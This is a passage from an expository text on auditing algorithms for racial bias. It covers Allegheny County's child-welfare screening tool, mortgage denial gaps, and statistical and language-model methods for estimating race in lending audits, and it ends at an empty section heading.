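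Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help its hotline screeners decide which reports to investigate. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, the tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses earlier reports about the family and court, jail and birth records, but not race. The county's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal is a decision by officials and can differ from harm, just as the hospital software's target, cost, differed from illness.

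The tool scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "high risk" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception. If the scores are low and the children are older, the screener sees a "low risk" notice that recommends closing the report. State law requires the county to investigate all reports of abuse, so the tool affects only the rest, which mostly allege neglect. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

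The county's page describes the tool as part of current practice, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call its third version the most recent. But Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of worries about racial equity or the effect on Black families.

### Inputs that track poverty

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group audited the version in use in 2021. Their data, which the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes, covered reports from 2010 to 2014 and had about 800 variables. Several inputs record whether anyone in the household has ever appeared in a county or state system:

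| Record in the household | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

The audit counts a household as Black if at least one person on the report is Black. Three more inputs concern mental-health and addiction services. Among people in the data whose inputs were otherwise identical, scores were up to three points higher if the alleged perpetrator had ever used such services. These records come from public agencies and usually omit private treatment, so they reflect income as well as health.

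These inputs are proxies for race, but the benefits record would be a poor control for poverty. Nearly every Black household has one, so it hardly separates poor Black families from better-off ones. Controlling for it would leave most of the income difference, which could produce a false line between race and the score in the graph, as in the simulation with badly measured poverty.

The household rule also complicates the audit because the displayed score can come from a sibling of the child in the report. If the auditor has only that child's records, race can remain linked to the displayed score through the records of the other children.

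### Are Black families reported more because they are poorer?

Researchers have argued for decades about why child-protection agencies receive more reports about Black children. Drake (2011), in *Racial Bias in Child Protection*, contrasted two explanations. Under the "risk model", Black children are more exposed to poverty and other hazards, which lead to more maltreatment and so to more reports. Under the "bias model", the difference comes from how people treat Black families.

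*Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* (Drake, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested the bias model with national records from 2005 to 2019. Black children were reported slightly less than twice as often as white children. The Black-white ratios for child poverty, single parenthood, teenage births and adults without a high school degree were all higher, between 2 and about 3. The ratios for infant mortality, homicide injury and deaths that agencies attributed to maltreatment were also higher. If reporters were singling out Black families, the ratio for reports should have been higher than these other ratios, not lower.

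Drake and colleagues do not calculate a ratio adjusted for poverty. They cite five earlier studies that adjusted for income and family circumstances and found that Black children's report rates were similar to white children's or slightly lower. This means an adjusted ratio of about 1 or just below.

Comparing poverty rates by race gives weaker evidence than an adjusted ratio. In 2019, 31% of Black children and 10% of white children were poor, a ratio of about 3. Poverty alone would produce the same ratio in reports only if every reported child were poor. If people reported poor children of either race five times as often as other children, the ratio for reports would be 1.6. For it to reach 1.9, they would have to report poor children about 8.5 times as often, which is a demanding requirement. However, a yes/no measure of poverty understates the difference between the groups if poor Black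 families are also poorer than poor white families, or poor for longer.

Drake and colleagues did adjust for income when they studied what happens after a report, along with age, sex, type of maltreatment and type of reporter. After these adjustments, a Black child's odds of a confirmed finding of maltreatment in 2017 were 0.82 times a white child's, and the odds of entering foster care were 0.78 times. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) In 2007, the ratios were 0.99 and 1.21. The data did not include Pennsylvania.

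The first reason to be careful with these figures is that they measure a child's income as the median for the child's race in the child's county. In St. Louis County, Missouri, for example, every Black child was assigned an income of $43,801 and every white child $77,989. Within a county, this variable is just another label for race. The model can separate income from race only by comparing counties with larger and smaller racial income gaps, and it never compares a poor Black child with an equally poor white child.

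The second is selection, since the odds describe only children whom somebody has reported. If people reported Black families on weaker grounds, investigators would find less maltreatment in those reports, and Black children would have lower odds of a confirmed finding. We would expect a figure of 0.82 from fair investigators and biased reporters, though it is also compatible with no bias at all.

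Some evidence points towards bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite older studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss it if the child was white. They also cite recent work in Michigan by Baron and others, which compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children, and call screeners accounted for up to 19% of that difference.

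### Income and hardship give different answers

*What kind of "poverty" predicts CPS contact* (Thomas and Waldfogel, 2022) uses a survey of 3,517 families with children born in large American cities around 1999. The survey recorded each family's income, which the national records lack. By the time the child was about five, 11% of the Black mothers and 6% of the white mothers said that child protective services had contacted them.

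Before any adjustment, white families had 0.58 times the odds of contact that Black families had. After adjusting for income, the odds ratio was 1.02, so the gap was gone, although the 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 1.50. When Thomas and Waldfogel adjusted for severe material hardship instead of income, the odds ratio was still 0.58. They counted a family as having severe hardship if it reported at least two kinds of unmet need, such as going without food, housing, medical care or utilities because it couldn't afford them.

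Families who suffered hardship had 3.7 times the odds of contact, but hardship could not explain the racial gap because it was about equally common among Black families (9%) and white families (8%). Income differed much more, averaging 1.3 times the poverty line for Black families and 3.1 times for white families. An auditor who measured poverty by hardship would therefore draw a line between race and contact in the graph, while one who measured it by income would not, even for the same families.

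Income also predicted contact more strongly in white families. An increase in income equal to the poverty line multiplied the odds of contact by 0.48 for white families and by 0.73 for Black families. Thomas and Waldfogel suggest that poverty is so widespread among Black families that it is less useful for identifying the ones at risk. This result is fragile, because income no longer predicted contact significantly in any group once they held hardship and other family characteristics fixed. But Wulczyn, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Poverty, and Foster Care Placement in the United States*, found a similar pattern in different data covering hundreds of counties in 18 states. Foster care placements rose much more steeply with white child poverty than with Black child poverty. This is only indirect support, because county averages cannot show which families had children placed in foster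 care.

### Why one slope for poverty misleads

A partial correlation adjusts for poverty with a single straight line. If the slopes differ between groups, the adjusted gap depends on who is in the sample. In an invented example with incomes like those in the survey, the rate of contact among Black families is 8.5% at zero income and falls by 1 percentage point each time income rises by the amount of the poverty line. Among white families, it starts at 10% and falls by 2 points. Incomes average 1.3 times the poverty line for Black families and 3.1 times for white families, with the same spread in both groups.

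Average contact is then 7.2% for Black families and 3.8% for white families, a raw gap of 3.4 points. At the poverty line, white families have slightly more contact (8% against 7.5%). At three times the poverty line, Black families have more (5.5% against 4%). A regression with one slope for everyone reduces all this to a single number:

| White share of the sample | Adjusted gap (percentage points) | Income at which the gap really is that size |
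|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.15 | 2.65 times the poverty line |
| 50% | 0.70 | 2.2 times |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.75 times |
| 89% | 0 | 1.5 times |

In the last sample, Black and white families with the same income have different rates of contact at every income except one. The partial correlation between race and contact is still exactly zero, so the graph has no line between them, and more records would not change that. To find the difference, the auditor has to let the slope of contact on income differ by race and then report the gap at several incomes.

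### Is poverty a confounder or a mediator?

Poverty can mediate the effect of race on reports, or share a cause with race, such as ancestry. It cannot confound race and reports, because it does not affect a child's race. Thomas and Waldfogel trace the link between race and poverty to policy, including racial segregation, mass incarceration, and the exclusion of many occupations from Social Security and minimum wage laws. On that account, the poverty that an auditor holds fixed is partly a result of discrimination.

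What does the coefficient for race mean after such an adjustment? Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson answered this in 2014, in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*. It is hard to say what it would mean to change a person's race, so they suggested imagining a change in the other variable. Suppose that Black families had the same distribution of incomes as white families. The adjusted coefficient can then stand for the gap that would remain, and the drop from the raw gap to the adjusted one for the part that would disappear. With x for income, the remaining gap is

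Σ E(contact | Black, x) · P(x | white) − E(contact | white)

where the sum runs over all incomes. In the invented example, Black families with white families' incomes would have a contact rate of 8.5 − 3.1 = 5.4%. The remaining gap would be 1.6 points, and equal incomes would remove the other 1.8. None of the one-slope regressions in the table gives 1.6. The coefficient has VanderWeele and Robinson's meaning only if the slopes are equal or the analyst allows for the difference.

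This reading has the advantage that it applies whether race caused the poverty or only shares a history with it, because equal incomes would close the same part of the gap in both cases. But it relies on the strong assumption that nothing outside the data affects both income and contact among families of the same race. Thomas and Waldfogel name mental illness, partner violence and involvement with the criminal justice system as possible exceptions, and they present their results as correlations.

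If the assumption holds, a figure of 1.02 after adjusting for income means that the gap in contact would vanish if Black families had the same incomes as white families. "It is only poverty" would then be a correct summary of the statistics. The gap would also be an effect of past discrimination, to the extent that discrimination made those families poor. The coefficient measures how much of the gap runs through income, not why incomes differ.

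Drake and colleagues would accept much of this. They write that segregation and its legacy are essential to understanding why Black children have more contact with child protection than similarly disadvantaged Hispanic children. They make the narrower claim that the racial gap mostly arises before anyone reports a family, so changing how agencies behave would not close it. They are right that the choice of policy depends on where the gap arises. If Black children face more danger, an agency that investigated them less to equalise the rates would leave some of them unprotected. Comparing equally poor families is also a sensible way to check whether a screener treats similar families alike.

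Their argument has a gap, though, in the step from poverty to reports. Thomas and Waldfogel cite evidence that people are bad at telling poverty from neglect, and a family that relies on free food and used clothing can attract a report even if the children's needs are met. Many states' laws say that poverty alone is not neglect. If reporters and agencies confuse poverty with neglect, then even a disparity that arises entirely through poverty is partly due to mistaken reports.

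### The dispute over the tool

The ACLU's audit found that the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households "high risk". Much of this difference comes from showing one result per household. Among individual children, the two groups had similar shares at every score except 1 and 20. Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size, so the number of children does not account for the household gap.

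The auditors also refitted the model without the contested inputs, as an agency could do with COMPAS. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. Without the juvenile probation records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Dropping those records, the mental-health records and all the "ever in" records together lowered it by less than 0.01. The county could therefore have left them all out while barely reducing its own measure of accuracy.

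Leaving out these inputs would not necessarily have closed the racial gap. They overlap with other inputs, so the model works almost as well without any one group of them, and after refitting, the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information about race. Without the probation records, the share labelled high risk fell by over 10% among families who had such a record, but that figure doesn't measure how far the 13-point gap between Black and other households would have narrowed.

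The ACLU says that it asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by the time of publication. The county did respond to an earlier analysis, by a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. This group had compared what screeners decided with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the score. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that their data contained errors in the numbers identifying children and recommended a different way of excluding families with open cases. Eight days later, the county sent new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything and published both sets of figures:

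| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Original: screeners with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Rerun: score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Rerun: screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held up in the rerun, where the score alone would still have produced a much larger racial gap than the screeners who used it. But the accuracy result reversed. The score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in the original analysis and 2 points less accurate in the rerun. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data cannot show which is better.

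Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The size of the gap also depends on an assumed cut-off. In the rerun, the score-only rule selects 58% of all children for investigation, more than the screeners did. If it selected only the children for whom the tool makes investigation the default, it would select 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. This 11.7-point gap is smaller than the rerun's 17.9 points but still larger than the screeners' 7.1.

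Allegheny County's general defence of the tool is that the score supports professional judgment rather than replacing it. The county also cites an ethical review by two outside academics, who considered the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach.

### What the tool changed

These figures describe the score or decisions made with it. They do not show whether Black families would have been better or worse off without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to answer that question using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to September 2019. For reports since 2013, they could calculate the score that the latest version of the tool would have given, even for those made before the tool existed.

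Before the tool was introduced, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children. The difference was 6.4 points after holding fixed the tool's score, the type of allegation, the children's ages and other details. In a conditional-independence graph, this remaining difference would appear as an edge between race and the screener's decision. The edge's partial correlation is about 0.05, so the graphical lasso could easily delete it, even though it represents a difference of about 6 investigations per 100 reports.

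The study then used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the investigation rate for white children after August 2016 from the change for Black children. If Black families are poorer, and this raises their investigation rate by the same amount before and after that date, the subtraction removes that amount, so the researchers don't need to measure poverty, choose a slope for it or decide whether it is a mediator.

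By this calculation, the tool cut the gap in investigations by 3.3 points, or 31%. With the score and other details held fixed, the cut was 3.1 points, or 48%. The cut was largest among the highest-scoring reports, where the gap started at 9.2 points and fell by 6.0. That fits how the tool works, since a default that applies to every high-scoring family leaves less room for screeners to treat families differently.

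The design assumes that the two investigation rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. Another effort to reduce disparities in 2016, or a change in poverty or drug use that affected one group more, would violate this assumption. The opioid epidemic, for example, mainly affected white communities, which is partly why Rittenhouse and colleagues adjust for the type of allegation and for drug and alcohol concerns. They found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, although their quarterly estimates are noisy. In the yearly estimates, the gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly returned, and the reduction lasted only among high-scoring reports.

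The rerun by Stapleton and colleagues is another reason for caution. Their data start in 2015 and count children instead of reports. In those data, the raw gap fell by 0.7 points, from 7.8 before the tool to 7.1 after it. Stapleton and colleagues did not treat this as an estimate of the tool's effect because too much else could have changed. The shorter baseline may explain some of the difference from 3.3 points, which suggests that the estimate depends on which earlier years serve as the comparison.

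Rittenhouse and colleagues could relax the assumption for removals from home. The county investigates every abuse report regardless of its score, so these reports show how the racial gap in removals changed for reasons other than the score. This matters because the gap was also narrowing elsewhere. In the counties Wulczyn and colleagues studied, Black children entered foster care at 3.17 times the white rate in 2000 and 2.17 times in 2015.

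Among neglect reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.9 points after the tool was introduced. The gap among abuse reports hardly changed, so subtracting that change gives a similar fall of 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap. This second estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 0.1. It also depends on the assumption that, without the tool, the racial gap would have changed by the same amount for abuse and neglect reports.

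A smaller gap could still leave children worse off, so the researchers also measured screening errors. They counted a closed report as a missed case if a child on it entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. The larger proportional drop for white children suggests that the tool narrowed the gap partly by leading screeners to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have left alone. Screeners were still roughly 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than white children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, down from 9 to 10 points. These measures use foster care as a sign of maltreatment, so any bias in decisions to remove children would distort them.

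Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it, as the paper discloses. Putnam-Hornstein also co-wrote the 2023 study by Drake and colleagues. The paper's results are compatible with those of the tool's critics. The score can rate Black families as riskier, and would produce a large gap if the county followed it blindly, while still reducing the gap that screeners had produced on their own.

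A randomised trial of a similar tool in another county avoids the assumption about trends. In Grimon and Mills (2026), *Better Together?*, teams of social workers could consult a score for a random selection of 4,681 cases, with no default decision. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, which brought the rate close to that of other low-scoring children. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, fewer than 200 cases, and Grimon and Mills advise more caution about this result than about their others.

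## Lending models: adjusting for credit variables when race is guessed

US lenders must ask mortgage applicants for their race and report it to regulators. Since 2018, all but the smallest lenders have also had to report each applicant's credit score and debts, so a mortgage auditor can adjust for much of what the lender looked at. Credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask about race, so their auditors have to guess it, usually from surnames and addresses. The guess is related to how rich the neighbourhood is.

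### Mortgage denials when race is recorded

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential reports on about 9.7 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied Black applicants 11.6 percentage points more often than white applicants. The gap shrank as the researchers held more variables fixed:

| Variables held fixed | Black-white denial gap (points) |
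|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| County and month, loan amount, income, whether someone applied jointly | 8.4 |
| Also credit score | 5.0 |
| Also loan as a share of the home's value, debt payments as a share of income | 3.2 |
| Also the lender | 2.7 |
| Also the census tract | 2.3 |

Income and the other basic loan facts account for 3.2 points of the gap, and adding the credit score removes another 3.4. These shares depend on the order in which the variables are added, because income and credit scores overlap. Income is also a poor measure of wealth, and the data do not include savings. Still, an auditor who had only income, as auditors of mortgage data did before 2018, would have found a gap more than three times as large as the one in the last row.

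The researchers sorted credit scores into bands, mostly 10 points wide, and gave each combination of credit score, loan share and debt share its own denial rate. A curved relationship is therefore much less likely to explain the remaining gap than it was with ProPublica's three age bands.

Lenders ran most of these applications through automated underwriting systems from government-backed mortgage institutions. These systems recommend for or against approval, and an underwriter at the lender then decides. Among the nearly 9 million applications with a recommendation, the denial gap was 9.1 points. It fell to 4.3 points after controlling for the recommendation, and to 2.0 points after also controlling for the credit variables and other details.

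A gap of 2.0 points corresponds to a partial correlation of roughly 0.03. Detecting it takes about 5,000 applications, so an audit of one small lender would usually miss it.

### An edge from a program that does not use race

The automated systems are not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for it such as neighbourhood. Yet among applicants with the same recorded credit variables, they were 1.5 percentage points more likely to recommend against a Black applicant than a white one. Bhutta and colleagues attribute this to risk factors that the systems use but the data lack, such as cash reserves. So the graph has an edge between race and the output of a program known not to use race. The COMPAS edge may have arisen the same way, but in lending the main inputs are public and a regulator reviews the two most widely used systems every quarter.

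The lenders' 2.0-point gap is already adjusted for the automated recommendation, so we can't subtract the 1.5 points from it. Lenders can also have stricter requirements than the automated systems. To see whether such requirements explain the remaining gap, the researchers measured how often each of the 100 largest lenders denied white applicants with given credit variables. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants also had larger adjusted gaps for Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63). The gap was 0.7 points in the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third, although the strict lenders' applicants looked no riskier.

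This suggests that at least part of the remaining gap comes from requirements that lenders apply to everyone. It doesn't rule out bias, since a biased lender that denies more people also has more chances to deny them unequally. The explanation is also weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Their adjusted denial gaps were 0.9 and 1.4 points, but their gaps in the automated recommendations were only 0.0 and 0.2 points, so the factors that the systems consider explain little of their denial gaps.

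Lenders often gave incomplete applications or verification problems as the reason for these extra denials. Either reason could reflect the applicants' circumstances or how much help the lender gave them. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were about 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays.

Automation did not remove the racial gap in loan denials. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that from 2009 to 2015 in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. But Bhutta and colleagues note that this line of research did not hold credit scores fixed. When they did, the remaining Black-white gap in denials was 1.9 percentage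 points larger at online lenders than elsewhere. Online lenders also denied more applicants overall, which may explain some of the difference.

The remaining gap of 2.0 points is much smaller than the roughly 8 points that a study of Boston lenders found for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s, also using detailed credit information. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the difference to better compliance with fair-lending law. They also note that earlier discrimination, for instance by employers, may have lowered the credit scores they adjust for. The 2.0 points therefore measure what lenders might be adding to applicants' existing disadvantages.

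### Who decides which variables are legitimate

Every credit variable in the table is a proxy for race. The average credit score, for example, was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants. These variables also help predict whether someone will repay, so in lending a variable is often both a proxy and a legitimate predictor.

Bhutta and colleagues describe the legal test as whether the lender can justify a variable as a business necessity. Credit history and debt usually pass because they predict default. A lender's extra requirements are harder to judge. The researchers found that stricter lenders' loans went seriously overdue less often than other loans with similar recorded credit variables, which supports the lenders' case. But the government bears most of the risk on many of these loans, so they doubt that the stricter standards are entirely justified.

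Neighbourhood is the clearest example of a variable auditors should hesitate to hold fixed. If a lender avoided Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, adjusting for census tract would remove the evidence of it. In the table, this adjustment lowers the gap only from 2.7 to 2.3 points, which suggests that redlining within counties accounts for at most a small part of the gap.

Lenders and the mortgage institutions choose the variables, and regulators and courts can reject their choices. The choices also change over time; for example, Fannie Mae's underwriting program ignored rent payments in 2018 and 2019 but later began to count them, which could help people who had always paid rent but seldom borrowed. A conditional-independence graph takes the list of variables as given.

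### Guessing race from a surname and an address

For loans other than mortgages, the usual substitute for recorded race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census tables of surnames by race with census counts of who lives where:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(place | race) × P(surname | race)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. The first two factors together give the racial make-up of the place, and the third adjusts it for the surname. Multiplying the factors assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race.

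Suppose that, in a population with only Black and white people, 4 in 1,000 Black people and 2 in 1,000 white people have a certain surname. In a neighbourhood that is 60% Black, we would expect 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 Black people and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 white people with this surname per 1,000 residents. Someone there with the surname therefore has a 2.4 / 3.2 = 75% chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 10% Black, the expected numbers are 0.4 and 1.8, and the chance is 18%. An auditor who assigns everyone to the likelier group would correctly label a Black person with this surname in the first neighbourhood but mislabel them as white in the second.

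Neighbourhoods with few Black residents tend to be richer, so BISG's mistakes are related to income. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) measured this using North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and over 65% in the richest. The error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for each additional $10,000 of neighbourhood income.

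### How the guess distorts a gap

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, used BISG in a case against a car lender that ended in a $98 million payment. Critics objected that the method exaggerated racial gaps in mortgage data, where they could check its guesses against recorded race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens.

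In their example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses race from the neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich one as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and so finds a gap of 100 points.

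The guess measures neighbourhood more closely than it measures race. In this example, approval has a correlation of 0.4 with true race and 1 with guessed race. If the auditor's data lack income, the false line will be stronger in a graph drawn with guessed race than in one drawn with true race.

An alternative is to let each person count partly towards each group. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to the advantaged group adds 0.7 of a person to that group's average and 0.3 to the other's. In the example this weighting gives the right answer, 40 points. To see when it fails, let A be 1 for members of the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, Y the decision, and p(Z) the probability of belonging to the advantaged group given the surname and address Z. The true average for the group is E[A·Y] / P(A=1), and the weighted one is E[p(Z)·Y] / P(A=1). Subtracting the first from the second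 gives

error = −E[(A − p(Z))·Y] / P(A=1) = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A=1)

The error is zero if race and the decision are uncorrelated among people with the same surname and address. If the lender favours the advantaged group among such people, the covariance is positive and the weighted average for that group is too low. The disadvantaged group's average is too high for the same reason, so weighting understates the gap.

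Suppose the lender in the example approves 75% of people in the rich neighbourhood and 25% in the poor one, then moves each group's rate up or down by 5 points according to race:

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap from likeliest group | Gap from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours treated alike (75% and 25%) | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Advantaged group favoured by 10 points | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Disadvantaged group favoured by 10 points | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

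If the lender favours one group by 10 points, the weighted gap changes by only 1.6 points. Weighting therefore misses 84% of the difference in how the lender treats neighbours of different races, which is what an auditor most wants to find. Better information about race, such as distinctive surnames, would reduce the share that weighting misses.

Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerates the gap in all three rows, but it doesn't always. Differences in approval rates between neighbourhoods bias the estimate upwards, while favouring the advantaged group within a neighbourhood biases it downwards. Chen and colleagues found that the upward bias was stronger in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with race guessed from census tract alone, so assigning races overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Weighting understated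 those gaps.

The size of the overstatement also depended on how probable a race had to be before the auditor assigned it. Requiring a probability of 90% produced a larger error than requiring 50%, and it left 63% of applicants with no assigned race. The 50% threshold did better only because opposite errors happened to offset each other more closely, so there is no reason to expect it to do better elsewhere.

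### BIRDiE and a different independence assumption

Weighting works when race and the decision are unrelated among applicants who share the same surname, address and any other information used to guess race. An auditor who uses weighting to look for a direct edge between race and the decision has therefore assumed that the edge doesn't exist.

Chen and colleagues note that this assumption holds automatically when an algorithm computes the decision and the race guess uses all of the algorithm's inputs. For a credit model, this would require knowing how race relates to credit scores and debts as well as to surnames and addresses, but census tables have no data on credit scores or debts.

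*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption with one about surnames. Its method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), assumes that surname is independent of the outcome given race, address and other recorded variables. Race can then affect the outcome directly, but two people who match on these variables should have the same chance of a loan whatever their surnames.

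A small invented example shows how this helps. In one neighbourhood, 80% of people with surname M are Black and 20% of people with surname N are, and everyone else is white. The lender denies 18% of the Ms and 12% of the Ns. If surnames matter only through race, the denial rates for Black applicants (b) and white applicants (w) must satisfy

0.8b + 0.2w = 0.18

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.12

The solution is b = 20% and w = 10%, a gap of 10 points. With equal numbers of Ms and Ns, weighting would give 16.8% and 13.2%, a gap of 3.6 points. BIRDiE uses a statistical model to apply the same idea to thousands of surnames at once and to handle the random variation in small groups.

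McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 percentage points. The standard BISG estimate was 24.1 points, and the estimate from their preferred version of BIRDiE was 48.5. BIRDiE can also be applied in steps to condition on variables whose distribution by race is initially unknown. In a credit audit, these could include credit scores.

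The assumption fails if a lender reacts to the surname itself. It also fails when racial categories are too broad. Among Asian Americans, for example, the surname Gupta suggests Indian ancestry and a higher income, so it can predict loan approval even with race fixed. McCartan and colleagues propose using information about more specific ethnic groups to reduce this problem.

### How much the data can say without either assumption

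In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) assume neither kind of independence and calculate the full range of racial gaps in decisions that are compatible with an auditor's data. One dataset links decisions to surnames and addresses, and another links surnames and addresses to race. Many different gaps are usually compatible with both datasets because neither links race directly to decisions.

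We can apply this idea to the two neighbourhoods and the lender that favours the advantaged group by 10 points. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the lender approves 77 of them. At least 7 of those approvals must have gone to the disadvantaged group, and at most 30 did. In the poor neighbourhood the lender approves 23 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to the disadvantaged group. The disadvantaged group therefore has between 7 and 53 of the 100 approvals, and the advantaged group has the rest. The gap could be anything from 86 points in favour of the advantaged group to 6 points against it.

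The true gap is 30 points, but these data are not enough to tell even which group does better. If the lender approved everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, both ends of the range would be 40 points, because the address would determine the decision. Kallus and colleagues show that the conditions for an exact answer are unrealistically strong. Better proxies narrow the range, and so do mild assumptions about how smoothly outcomes change with the proxies.

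An auditor could report this range alongside the BISG or BIRDiE estimate. The finding of a gap depends on an untestable assumption about surnames or neighbours if the range includes zero, but not if the whole range is above zero.

### Guessing race with a language model

Relying less on addresses can also reduce the income problem. Language models are trained on text that includes many full names alongside descriptions of people's backgrounds, so Dasanaike used them to guess voters' races. The models only classified names and had no part in any lending decision.

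In a January 2026 paper, Dasanaike tested guesses of race on a sample of North Carolina voters with equal numbers from four racial groups. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given a full name and county, was right for 83.5% of the voters. Standard BISG was right for 68.9%. Gemini's errors for Black voters had no statistically significant relationship with neighbourhood income, although the p-value of 0.06 was close to the usual threshold.

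The October paper is less favourable. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gives BISG first and middle names as well, which raises its accuracy in North Carolina to 78.4%. The paper also extends the income analysis to four states, again comparing Gemini with BISG. For each additional $10,000 of neighbourhood income, the odds of classifying a Black voter as white were multiplied by:

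| State | BISG | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Alabama | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| South Carolina | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Florida | 1.09 | 1.11 |

All four of Gemini's figures are statistically significant. Gemini roughly halved the income bias for Black voters in three states but did not reduce it in Florida. It also did not reduce the bias for Hispanic voters, because those with names that sound white tend to live in richer neighbourhoods. A method that ignored addresses would still have this bias.

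An auditor cares more about errors in the estimated gap than about individual mistakes. Dasanaike compared the gaps between white voters and three minority groups in Florida and North Carolina with the gaps calculated from recorded race. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Votes frequently | Lives in a higher-income area | Registered Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
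| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

Gemini did best on voting and neighbourhood income, which vary a lot from place to place, while BIRDiE did best on party registration. BIRDiE often overestimated the racial gaps in the other two outcomes. In North Carolina, Black voters were 15.8 points less likely than white voters to live in a higher-income area, but BIRDiE's estimate was 26.7 points. However, Dasanaike left location out of the outcome model. McCartan and colleagues' assumption holds location fixed, so this result is more a warning about how auditors apply the method than evidence against it.

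Loan denials probably resemble all three outcomes in some ways. They vary by neighbourhood because income and credit scores do, but any difference in how a lender treats neighbours of different races would more closely resemble the gap in party registration. The language model estimated that gap at 40.5 points for Black voters in North Carolina, when the true figure was 58.3, so it would probably understate unequal treatment by a lender too.

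The usual measures of uncertainty don't reveal these errors either. Dasanaike trained a small classifier on Gemini's labels, drew each voter's race repeatedly from the classifier's probabilities, and used the spread of the results to build intervals for the gaps. The intervals contained the true gap in 5 of 12 comparisons for the two geographic outcomes and in none of 6 for party registration. In a mortgage audit, an error of even 2 points from guessing race would be as large as the adjusted gap that Bhutta and colleagues found with recorded race.

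### What fair-lending law asks

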